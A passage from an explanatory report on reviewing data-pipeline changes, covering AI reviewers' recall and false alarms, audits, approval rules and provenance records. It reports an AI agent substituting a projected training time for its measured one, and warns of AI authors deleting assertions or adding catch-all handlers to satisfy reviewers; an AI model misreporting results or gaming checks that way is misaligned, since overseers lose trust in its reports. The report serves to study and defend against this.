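where p is the share of changes that are faulty, r is the recall and f is the false-positive rate. If 100 of the 1,000 changes were faulty, the same reviewer would find 30 of them and raise 144 false alarms, so 17% of its flags would be right. A team with few faults will therefore find the same reviewer more annoying than a team with many.

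The table applies this arithmetic to several of the set-ups in Dong's study, again assuming 20 faulty changes in 1,000.

| Set-up | Recall | False-positive rate | Faults found | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra, eight readings | 30.0% | 16.0% | 6 | 157 | 3.7% |
| The same, with one added instruction | 60.9% | 36.7% | 12 | 360 | 3.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, four readings | 32.7% | 10.7% | 7 | 105 | 5.9% |
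| Claude Sonnet 4.6, eight readings | 3.6% | 3.3% | 1 | 33 | 2.2% |
| Three models, twenty readings in all | 48.2% | 36.0% | 10 | 353 | 2.7% |

The table is a poor guide to which model to buy. Sonnet's flags look barely better than random ones, but this depends on what counts as a flag, because Sonnet graded few of its many objections as blocking. When Dong counted every objection, however minor, Sonnet flagged 59.1% of the faulty solutions and 34.0% of the correct ones, against 34.5% and 19.3% for Terra. Dong also ran Sonnet at a setting that makes its answers nearly identical each time, so repeated readings added little.

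### What the reviewer's instructions change

The added instruction in the table told the reviewer to "find what the visible tests do not cover". Dong first tried it with one reading on a smaller set. With the instruction, the reviewer flagged 25 of the 56 faulty solutions, up from 10, and 7 more of the 56 correct ones. On the full set, with eight readings, it flagged 67 of the 110 faulty solutions, up from 33.

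It's less clear that the instruction led to better code. After the author model revised its work once in response to the review, the share of solutions that passed the hidden tests was 5.4 percentage points higher with the instruction, but the interval ran from −0.9 to 12.1.

The task description also had a large effect. Another of Dong's studies used SciCode, a benchmark in which scientists divided research problems into steps and wrote numerical tests for each. The reviewer saw 81 faulty and 150 correct versions of the code, each covering one step and shown without tests. At first, the task text opened with the whole research problem, and in eight readings the reviewer flagged 87.7% of the faulty versions and 68.7% of the correct ones. Some objections to correct code were that a single step didn't solve the whole problem.

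Dong then rewrote the task text around the step without changing the code. The reviewer flagged 72.8% of the faulty versions and 36.0% of the correct ones. If 20 of 1,000 changes were faulty, false alarms would fall from 673 to 353 and faults found from about 18 to 15. The evidence for the drop in faults found is weaker (p = 0.06).

A team should therefore tell an AI reviewer what a change is supposed to deliver. But a narrow description can keep the reviewer from checking what matters. If the customer-support company asks only whether the two lines skip messages when language detection fails, the reviewer has no reason to check which messages are skipped.

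Some apparent false alarms are real findings. When Dong had the reviewer read the 150 correct solutions again, it flagged 20. A program then ran the inputs mentioned in the objections. In two cases, the solution's output differed from the reference solution's on an input that the hidden tests didn't cover. In nine, the outputs matched, and the other nine objections gave no usable input. A team measuring its own reviewer should therefore read the objections to supposedly correct changes before counting them as false alarms.

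### What the specification leaves open

The three models in the last row of the table failed to flag 57 of the 110 faulty solutions in any of the twenty readings. Two AI raters judged that 44 of these 57 (77%) had faults in behaviour that the written description didn't specify. In an invented example, a description asks for the longest word in a sentence but doesn't say what to do about a tie, while a hidden test requires the first of the tied words. A reviewer working from the description has no basis for rejecting a solution that returns a different tied word.

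This would explain a lot, but the evidence is weak. Dong made the classification after seeing the results, and one of the raters was the AI agent that ran the study. An earlier classification of the same 57 faults attributed 46 of them to inputs that the visible tests left out. A third model, given a slightly different question, put 38 of the 57 in the unsettled group, but it gave the same rating both times for only 7 of the 11 faults it rated twice.

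For 32 of the missed faults, Dong also had a model add one rule to the description, meant to settle the open question. The reviewer then correctly diagnosed 9 of the 32. It diagnosed none with the original description or with filler text of the same length added instead. In the other 23 cases, the added rule contradicted the hidden tests. The nine successes came from only five problems, so the evidence is weak (p = 0.06), but it suggests that a written rule has to be right as well as clear.

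Research code provides better evidence on the role of a specification, since the published paper describes what the code should do. For *SciCoQA*, Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026) collected 92 real cases in which a paper and its code disagreed, 42 from complaints on GitHub and 50 from reports by people who had tried to reproduce the results. A disagreement counted only if it meaningfully changed the method, for example if the code used a different formula. They gave 22 models the paper and the code and asked for a list of discrepancies. The best two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, each found 46.7% of the 92 cases.

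When the researchers supplied only the code, without the paper, recall on the real cases fell by an average of 19.2 points, or about half. The models still found some faults, partly because the code often came with a summary of the paper and partly because their training data may have included the paper.

The models most easily found steps that the paper described but the code lacked. They had the most trouble when the code did something important that the paper didn't mention. A reader can check the code for each step in a description, but code also contains many details that no description mentions, and most of them are harmless. The two-line change is one of these harder cases, because no document at the company says that the pipeline should drop 15,000 non-English messages.

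Precision was much higher than recall. Baumgärtner and Gurevych checked the models' answers on 20 papers by hand, including discrepancies between paper and code that nobody had reported before. Of the discrepancies each model reported, 88.0% of GPT-5's and 94.6% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's were real, but the models found only 51% and 41% of the 129 known discrepancies. A problem that one of these models reports is therefore probably real, but the model may well have missed others. Recall also fell as the paper and code got longer, which is a reason to give a model only the relevant part of a pipeline.

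A written limit on how many messages a filter may drop in each language would therefore help both AI and human reviewers, but they would still need to know how many it drops in each.

### New guards in revised code

When CrossAudit's AI reviewer blocks a piece of code, the model that wrote it gets up to three rounds of revision by default. An author under pressure to satisfy a reviewer, whether a person or a model, may remove the symptom and leave the fault. Specifications seldom cover this situation, but CrossAudit has a separate check for it. Before accepting a revision, the system refuses edits outside the part under review and alerts the reviewer to any new catch-all error handler, skipped test or deleted assertion (a line that stops the program when a stated condition is false).

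This check would probably flag the branch that labels a message "not urgent" whenever the classifier fails, if that branch first appeared in a revision. It would miss the two-line change, which has no error handler. Dong describes the feature but doesn't measure how many faults it finds or how often it raises false alarms. Deleting an assertion can be right, for instance when the assertion is wrong, so a reviewer still has to read each case.

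### Faults in the data itself

Dong also had AI reviewers read tables of data from four physical-science datasets, on subjects such as concrete strength and power-plant output. Each table had 120 rows and came with a description of every column and its unit. Half of the 280 tables were clean, and the other half each had one of seven faults, with 20 tables per fault.

A rule-based validator, written from the column descriptions before the tables existed, flagged 92 of the 140 faulty tables and none of the clean ones. GPT-5.6 Terra, with four readings, flagged 65 of the faulty tables and 4 of the clean ones. Together they flagged 112 of the faulty tables. The 20 that only the model flagged included 9 with mixed units and 9 with swapped columns. The model flagged one of these because three atoms whose radii spanned 135 picometres could not have an average radius of 1.6 picometres. The validator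 had no rule that combined those two columns.

The model did worse on faults that require comparing many rows. It flagged none of the 20 tables with duplicated rows, while the validator flagged all 20. Neither flagged any of the 20 tables in which the values to be predicted had moved to the wrong rows. In a pipeline, this last fault would attach labels to the wrong records. Each label would be valid and the share of each label would be unchanged, so only a comparison with the source or a trusted earlier version would expose it.

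Claude Haiku 4.5 was close to useless as a reviewer of these tables. It flagged 67 of the 140 clean tables, and in at least 48 of those cases it made a plainly false claim about the file, such as a wrong number of rows. Even the better model read only 120 rows at a time. On a full dataset, a program should do the counting, and the AI reviewer can then read the counts.

A related study tested whether wrong numbers in reports would be found. An automatic comparison caught all 49 reports that disagreed with the log of the run, but none of the 25 in which the log, the results file and the report all gave the same wrong number. The AI reviewer flagged 23 of those 25, usually by calculating from the code what the number should have been, although two of its calculations were wrong. It also flagged 12 of the 74 reports meant to be correct, and 8 of those objections were right because the study's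 own materials contained mistakes.

### Reviewers that can see the run

AI reviewers have done much better when they had records of what a program did. In *ReproBridge*, Wang, Meng and colleagues (2026) had AI agents re-run published machine-learning experiments. Other AI systems, called auditors, then checked whether each reported number came from the experiment the agent was supposed to run by tracing it back through the output file, the log and the script. An auditor could reject a number only for specific reasons, such as the agent copying a value without measuring it or computing the wrong statistic. Each objection counted only if it survived a separate attempt to refute it.

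Two people checked 818 outcomes, from 409 tasks in eight papers, and agreed that 39 were invalid.

| | Invalid outcomes found | Valid outcomes wrongly flagged | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 31 of 39 (79.5%) | 4 of 779 (0.5%) | 88.6% |
| Claude | 24 of 39 (61.5%) | 4 of 779 (0.5%) | 85.7% |

At Codex's rates, a team with 20 faulty changes in 1,000 would find 16 of them and have about 5 false alarms. These rates are less certain than they would be with 818 independent outcomes, because the outcomes come from only eight papers and many share the same code and records. The task also differs from code review. Access to the records, the short list of violations and the attempt at refutation may each have helped, and the comparison with human judgements doesn't separate their effects.

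In one case, an agent measured a training time of 32.5 seconds but reported 206 seconds, its projection for the full dataset. The measured times fell within the accepted range, so checking for plausible numbers wouldn't have exposed the substitution. The auditor could see from the records that somebody had edited the files after the program finished.

Wang and colleagues also came across a labelling fault that nobody had planted. The published code for one paper assigned all 10,000 validation images to a single class without raising an error. An AI agent preparing the experiment for reuse added a script that sorts the images by their true labels and a check that stops the run if the sorted images are missing. The validation loss, which measures how far off the model's predictions are, fell from 8.898 to 2.288, close to the paper's reported 2.303. A published result was available for comparison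 in this case, which is rare for a new dataset.

### Plausible but unsound designs

A pipeline change can also be wrong because the idea behind it is flawed, even if the code implements it correctly. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can judge an experiment's design before anyone runs it. It paired experiment plans from published machine-learning papers with copies that each had one methodological flaw, typically introduced by changing about 2% of the text. A model had to choose the sounder plan in each pair, and it scored only if it chose correctly in both orders of presentation. Random guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

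Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 77.9% of the 1,858 pairs of plans, and Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on about 43%. When the researchers scored each order separately, Opus 4.6 was right about 66% of the time, but it often changed its answer when they swapped the two plans.

The models had more difficulty judging a plan on its own. When they rated each plan from 0 to 100 without seeing the other, Opus 5 rated the sound version higher in 68.8% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Reviewing a small change is more like comparing two plans, because a diff shows the old and new code together, while a new pipeline has no earlier version to compare with.

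The models often identified the flaw in their explanations but excused it. Some accepted a flawed step because it was common practice or because the plan described it in detail, and others repeated the plan's own justification. Models reviewing code could easily excuse a flawed guard in the same way if it has a reassuring comment. Telling the models that one of the plans was flawed improved their choices, and naming the type of flaw helped further.

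These percentages are accuracies on pairs that always contain a flaw, so they don't measure how often a model would object to a sound plan. The benchmark also leaves out pairs that several models solved easily, and some of its answers are debatable. Ebadian and colleagues estimate from a human check that 86% of the pairs are valid. Reviewers accepted only 66% of the checked pairs that three of the strongest models all failed.

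A smaller case study has a similar limitation. In *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?* (2026), every model tested found that a paper on gesture recognition had probably used the same people's data for training and testing. This is encouraging because the models saw only the paper. But the researchers examined only one paper, which they believed to be flawed, so their result gives no false-positive rate.

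### Planted faults and natural ones

Many studies plant faults so that the researchers know where they are. Reviewers may find these much more easily than faults that arise by accident. In one of Dong's studies, a reviewer caught 90 of 92 planted faults over eight readings, while the same reviewer had caught 33 of the 110 natural ones. The planted faults were in different programming problems, which may explain part of the gap. Baumgärtner and Gurevych found a smaller gap in the same direction, with a best recall of 70.0% on model-generated discrepancies and 46.7% on real ones. GPT-5 achieved the 70.0% on discrepancies it had generated itself.

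One possible reason is that people who plant faults usually start with working code and change something specific. An accidental fault may instead come from a question nobody thought to answer, as with the language detector. A team that tests its AI reviewer by planting a swapped variable will learn little about whether the reviewer would notice a missing group of records.

AI reviewers that find most planted faults can also raise many false alarms. According to Dong, a 2026 study by Chelate and Heuer found that AI reviewers almost always detected planted flaws in statistical workflows but also flagged 17% to 50% of the correct scripts. If 20 of 1,000 changes were faulty, a reviewer that found all 20 would also flag between 167 and 490 correct changes at those rates. On Redwood Research's 2026 benchmark of deliberately altered research code, neither models nor people with AI help were reliable.

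A team can get more relevant figures by running an AI reviewer on its own past changes, including some that later needed repair. Even with 50 known faults, which is more than most teams will have in their data code, a measured recall of 30% has a margin of about 13 points either way. The known faults also exclude silent failures that nobody has noticed yet, so the reviewer's recall may be higher on known faults than on those that remain.

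## Who should approve a data change, and what record should it leave?

Somebody has to act on the results from comparisons, data checks and AI reviewers. If only the author of the two-line change sees that 15,000 non-English messages are missing, the company relies on one engineer to decide whether that matters. Approval rules determine who else has to look at the results, and a good record lets the company work out later which models the change affected.

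### Owners and second approvers

*Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) describes how Google tracks what goes into its models. Google's internal catalogue lists an owner for every dataset. An owner should know what the dataset is for, which a reviewer can't learn from the code. The owner of the customer messages, for example, may know that the company has promised to support customers in twelve languages.

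Requiring the dataset owner's approval helps only if the owner sees the change. The engineer who edits a language-detection step may belong to another team, and so may the reviewer. The review tool should add the owner of every dataset that the changed code writes as a reviewer. Owner approval also fails if the owner inherited the dataset recently and knows no more about it than the person making the change.

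Google's Binary Authorization for Borg is a set of controls meant to let a program run in production only if more than one person has reviewed and approved its code. Google introduced it to guard against an employee tampering with code or an outsider taking over an employee's computer. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on protecting models from tampering, recommends a similar rule for changes to datasets and to the algorithms that filter them.

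A second approver gives only limited extra protection against honest mistakes. Suppose half of all faulty changes contain a fault that shows in the code, and any one reviewer finds 60% of those. One reviewer then finds 30% of all faulty changes, and two working independently find 42%. More reviewers can't raise the figure above 50%, because the other half of the faulty changes show no fault in the diff. In the Chromium OS study of security defects, the number of reviewers made no measurable difference.

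A second approver is more useful if they know something the first doesn't. For the two-line change, the best choice might be someone who answers customers' messages. They may not read code, but they could look at 20 of the dropped messages and recognise real complaints.

### Separate roles for writing, approving and running

Even a careful approval doesn't help if the pipeline then runs with different code or settings. Suppose an engineer tries a minimum language confidence of 0.80 on her own computer, forgets about it, and uploads the resulting dataset. The reviewed configuration file still sets it to 0.50, so no colleague approved the setting that produced the dataset.

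A team can prevent this by letting only an automated service write to the storage that training jobs read. The service fetches the approved code and settings, then runs the code. *Development-time threats*, part of an AI security guide from the software security nonprofit OWASP, recommends separate roles for writing, reviewing and deploying a change. A small team can do this with two people because the service runs the code.

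Teams can also divide the work too finely. Banerjee and Aarne suggest giving different filtering stages to different teams, so that no insider understands the whole pipeline. They acknowledge that this reduces productivity and could lead to worse filters. It would also make it harder to notice when losses from separate guards add up.

### A prompt change that bypassed review

A written rule is not enough if people can get around it. Early on 14 May 2025, someone changed the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot. Grok's answers that week included controversial theories about "white genocide" in South Africa. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025), xAI called the change an "unauthorized modification" and said that it had bypassed its existing code review process for prompts.

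Cheddar's *Grok chatbot focus on South African politics was unauthorized* reports that xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, add checks so that employees couldn't change a prompt without review, and set up a team to respond to incidents around the clock. xAI had also blamed an unauthorised modification for an incident in February, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025).

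All of this is xAI's own account, and it concerns a prompt, not training data. Users saw the effect of the new prompt immediately, and xAI could undo the change by restoring the old text. A change to training data affects a model only after training, and undoing it usually means training again. The case still shows why the system that applies a change should itself check for an approval. Otherwise, the review rule depends on everyone choosing to follow it.

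### Changes that don't look like code

Many data pipelines also contain prompts. If a company reviews its Python files but lets anyone edit the grading prompt, much of its labelling code is unreviewed. The same applies to configuration files and label files, such as the list that maps old categories to new ones.

Deliveries from vendors are harder to review because they often arrive without a diff. Suppose an outside firm labels 50,000 messages a month for the customer-support company, and in June it tells its staff to mark any angry message as urgent. The July file would still pass checks for row count and valid labels. To catch the change, the company could ask for the current labelling instructions with every delivery and keep them in its repository, so that a diff would show any new wording. It could also send the vendor the same 500 messages every month and compare the labels.

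Old filters need review too, even though nobody has changed them. A team can give each special-case branch an expiry date:

```
rule:       exempt Northgate from duplicate removal
reason:     same long header on every message
owner:      support-data team
expires:    31 March 2027
on expiry:  keep the rule, ask the owner to renew or remove it
```

The last line matters because deleting an old rule automatically can do as much harm as keeping it, as in the product-number example from Google's engineers. When a rule expires, the owner can run the pipeline with and without it to see what it still does. This check might not have prevented Northgate's triple messages, because the owner might have renewed the exemption a week before the messages began.

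### Provenance, step by step

A provenance record lets a team check that a dataset really came from the code that people approved. For the customer messages, it could work like this:

1. The build service, which runs the pipeline, computes a hash of the input file. A hash is a short code calculated from the file's contents. Google's catalogue uses SHA-256, which gives 64 characters, and changing one letter in one message produces a completely different code.
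2. The service notes the exact version of the pipeline code and computes a hash of the settings. It also notes the version of the language detector.
3. It runs the pipeline in an environment that the engineer can't alter and computes a hash of the output.
4. It puts all this in a statement and signs it with a secret key that only the service holds. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the service signed the statement and that nobody has edited it since.
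5. Before training starts, the training job recomputes the hash of the dataset and verifies the signature. It also looks up whether reviewers approved that version of the code and settings. If any check fails, it stops.

The statement itself can be short:

```
output      support_messages_v42    sha256 9c1f...
input       raw_messages_2026_09    sha256 41d0...
code        version 7e3a...
settings    pipeline.yaml           sha256 b8e2...
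detector    version 3.1
made by     data-build service
signature   c05d...
```

The check before training catches some problems and misses others.

| What happened | Does training stop? |
|---|---|
| Somebody edited the dataset after the pipeline finished | Yes, because the hash no longer matches |
| An engineer uploaded a dataset made on her own computer | Yes, because the build service hasn't signed it |
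| The service ran a version of the code that nobody had approved | Yes, because the review system has no approval for it |
| An outside translation service changed its model without changing the version number | No |
| Reviewers approved the two lines, and the pipeline skipped 15,000 non-English messages | No |

In the last case, the approved code was wrong, but every part of the record is correct. The build service ran that code on the right input, and nobody changed the result. The signature proves only where the dataset came from. A valid signature might even make people less inclined to question the data.

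The record becomes more useful once someone finds the fault. If the company retrains its model daily and discovers the missing messages after six months, about 180 models may be affected. With provenance records, it can look up which datasets the faulty version produced and which models trained on them. Chaudhuri and colleagues give this as a main reason for keeping such records, and include bugs in automated labellers among the risks. To repair the data, the company also needs the original messages, so it must keep the input as well as its hash.

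### What Google had and had not solved

When Chaudhuri and colleagues wrote their paper in April 2024, Google recorded a hash, an owner and a unique version number for each dataset. It also recorded the data's sources, but that record did not yet show whether anyone had tampered with a dataset. Google was looking into signatures for that purpose and was still introducing signed provenance for models.

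Teams may clean, copy or extend a dataset without giving it a new version number. Engineers often train a model in a series of improvised steps, and many training libraries let them add data to a run that has already started. A signed dataset therefore doesn't show what the model learned from unless the training job also records everything it loads. That record would also show if a dataset had been left out, as one was from Claude Opus 4's training.

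Google describes several ways to collect provenance information. The libraries that read and write data can record each use, but engineers may bypass them. Storage logs cover every file access, but it is often hard to tell which dataset a low-level log entry refers to. The most reliable way is to run each job in a sandbox that blocks access to any file not on a declared list, but then the whole organisation has to run its jobs there. Chaudhuri and colleagues warn that provenance is difficult to add to an existing workflow.

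Google had also not decided how detailed the record should be. One hash for the whole dataset shows that something changed, while a hash for each record shows which records changed. If the company had stored a hash for each customer message, it could have compared the lists from before and after the two-line change and found 18,000 entries missing. At 32 bytes each, a million hashes take up only 32 MB. Hashes for ten billion web pages would take up 320 GB, and the team would have to update and search that list for every version.

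Most of these measures concern the finished dataset. Google describes a rule that several people must approve a change to code. For datasets, the paper mentions that staff request access and compliance approvals before using one, but not who approves a change to its contents. Chaudhuri and colleagues consider it expensive or even infeasible for people to review the data with high confidence after every transformation.

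### What official and professional guidance asks for

The most detailed official guidance on development practices is *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), from NIST, the US standards institute. It recommends that developers keep "pipelines" and "reward models" in secure code storage and track versions of the tools that collect, pre-process and transform data. Their code review policies should cover "code for AI models and other related components". A qualified person who took no part in the design should review it.

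NIST lets each organisation decide whether people read the code, tools analyse it, or both. It presents the practices as a starting point to adapt, not a checklist, and they cover only cybersecurity. A reviewer could follow them all and still approve the two-line change, because losing non-English messages isn't a security weakness. One recommendation advises developers to log and validate the inputs and outputs of models, and to have problematic ones "sanitized or dropped". The two-line change resembles this recommendation because it drops messages, but it doesn't log them.

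The NSA (2025) published guidance on AI data security with the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance recommends a signed ledger of data changes that lets people add entries but not remove them. Whoever revises a dataset should sign the revision. The training job should check the database's certificate each time it reads the data. If the check fails, the team should abort training and audit the database. Companies that buy data should consider requiring a certificate that it contains no known compromised material.

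The NSA recommends protecting pipelines against tampering, but it doesn't ask anyone to review the code for mistakes. Some of its advice needs care because it focuses on attacks. It suggests removing statistically unusual records before training, which could remove valid ones, such as a two-word complaint in Icelandic in the customer data. It also says that an abrupt change in the data more likely points to an attack, while a gradual one suggests natural drift. A faulty pipeline change takes effect all at once, so it could be mistaken for an attack.

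OWASP's guidance comes closest to what would suit labelling code. In a passage about AI agents, it recommends keeping system prompts, human-feedback datasets, reward functions and configuration under version control, with restricted access and separate roles for author, reviewer and deployer. Elsewhere it recommends separate environments for preparing data and for training, and integrity checks against unauthorised changes and mistakes. A checksum will detect that somebody overwrote a file by accident, but not a mistake in the code that produced the file.

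The European Union's AI Act is binding, but its data rules apply only to some systems. The European Commission's *Article 10* gives the current text for high-risk systems. Developers must have suitable practices for preparing data, including "annotation, labelling, cleaning", and must examine the data for certain biases and gaps. The datasets must be "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Developers must also state their assumptions about what the data represent, which would include the assumption that a language detector fails only on empty forms.

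This fits the two-line change better than the security guidance does, because it concerns who is missing from the data. But Article 10 doesn't mention code review or who should approve a change, and a tool that sorts customer complaints probably wouldn't count as high-risk.

The requirements don't apply yet. A law that took effect on 27 July 2026 delayed key obligations, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The new dates for high-risk systems are 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026).

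| Guidance | On pipeline code | On who approves a change |
|---|---|---|
| NIST | Secure storage, version tracking, and a review policy that covers it | A qualified person outside the design work reviews the design |
| NSA | Protection against tampering | Whoever revises data signs the revision |
| OWASP | Integrity checks on source code; version control for reward functions | Separate author, reviewer and deployer, in the passage on agents |
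| EU AI Act, Article 10 | No mention of code, but covers labelling and cleaning | No mention |

### How strict to be

Approval takes time, and Banerjee and Aarne write that many of the protections they recommend impose "significant productivity taxes". The delay is easy to underestimate in research, where each experiment depends on the result of the last. If each experiment takes a day and needs a data change that waits another day for approval, the engineer completes half as many experiments.

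Requiring a second approver for every data change may also weaken the reviews. Suppose a team makes 1,000 data changes a year and 20 are faulty. The second approver will see a faulty change about once in every 50 reviews, and may never learn about the ones they missed. They might naturally start approving by habit, as reviewers may have done at the software company that doubled its output with AI.

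A reasonable compromise is to apply strict rules only to data that reaches a released model. If 100 of the 1,000 changes each year affect that data, and a strict review takes an hour, the outside approver spends 100 hours a year on reviews instead of 1,000. Engineers can experiment freely as long as the build service records what they did. When the team wants to use an experiment's data for a release, the owner and the outside approver review the changes that produced it.

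At that point, they should compare the new dataset with the one behind the last release, as well as reviewing each change. This would reveal a large combined loss of records from ten guards that had each passed review separately. The disadvantage is that by then the experiment has produced a good score and colleagues are waiting for the model, so an objection is much more disruptive than it would have been at the start. A quick early look at the dropped records, with no formal approval, would avoid some of these late arguments.

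The team also has to decide which data changes count as reaching a released model. An experimental model may write the synthetic messages that train the next product, so its own training data should meet the strict rules too. The test set and the graders matter as much, even though the released model never trains on them, because the company uses their scores to help decide whether to release it.

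Teams could also use the measured effect of a change to decide how much review it needs. NIST suggests something similar for security checks, with human approval required above a risk-based threshold. The customer-support company might require a second approver whenever a change drops or relabels more than 1% of any listed slice. The two-line change drops 25% of the non-English messages, so it would need a second approver, while a change that only renames a variable would not. The measured effect is a better guide than the size of the diff, but it depends on someone having listed the right slices. It also misses rules that take effect later, such as a fallback that runs only during an outage, so new guards should get a second approver whatever their measured effect.
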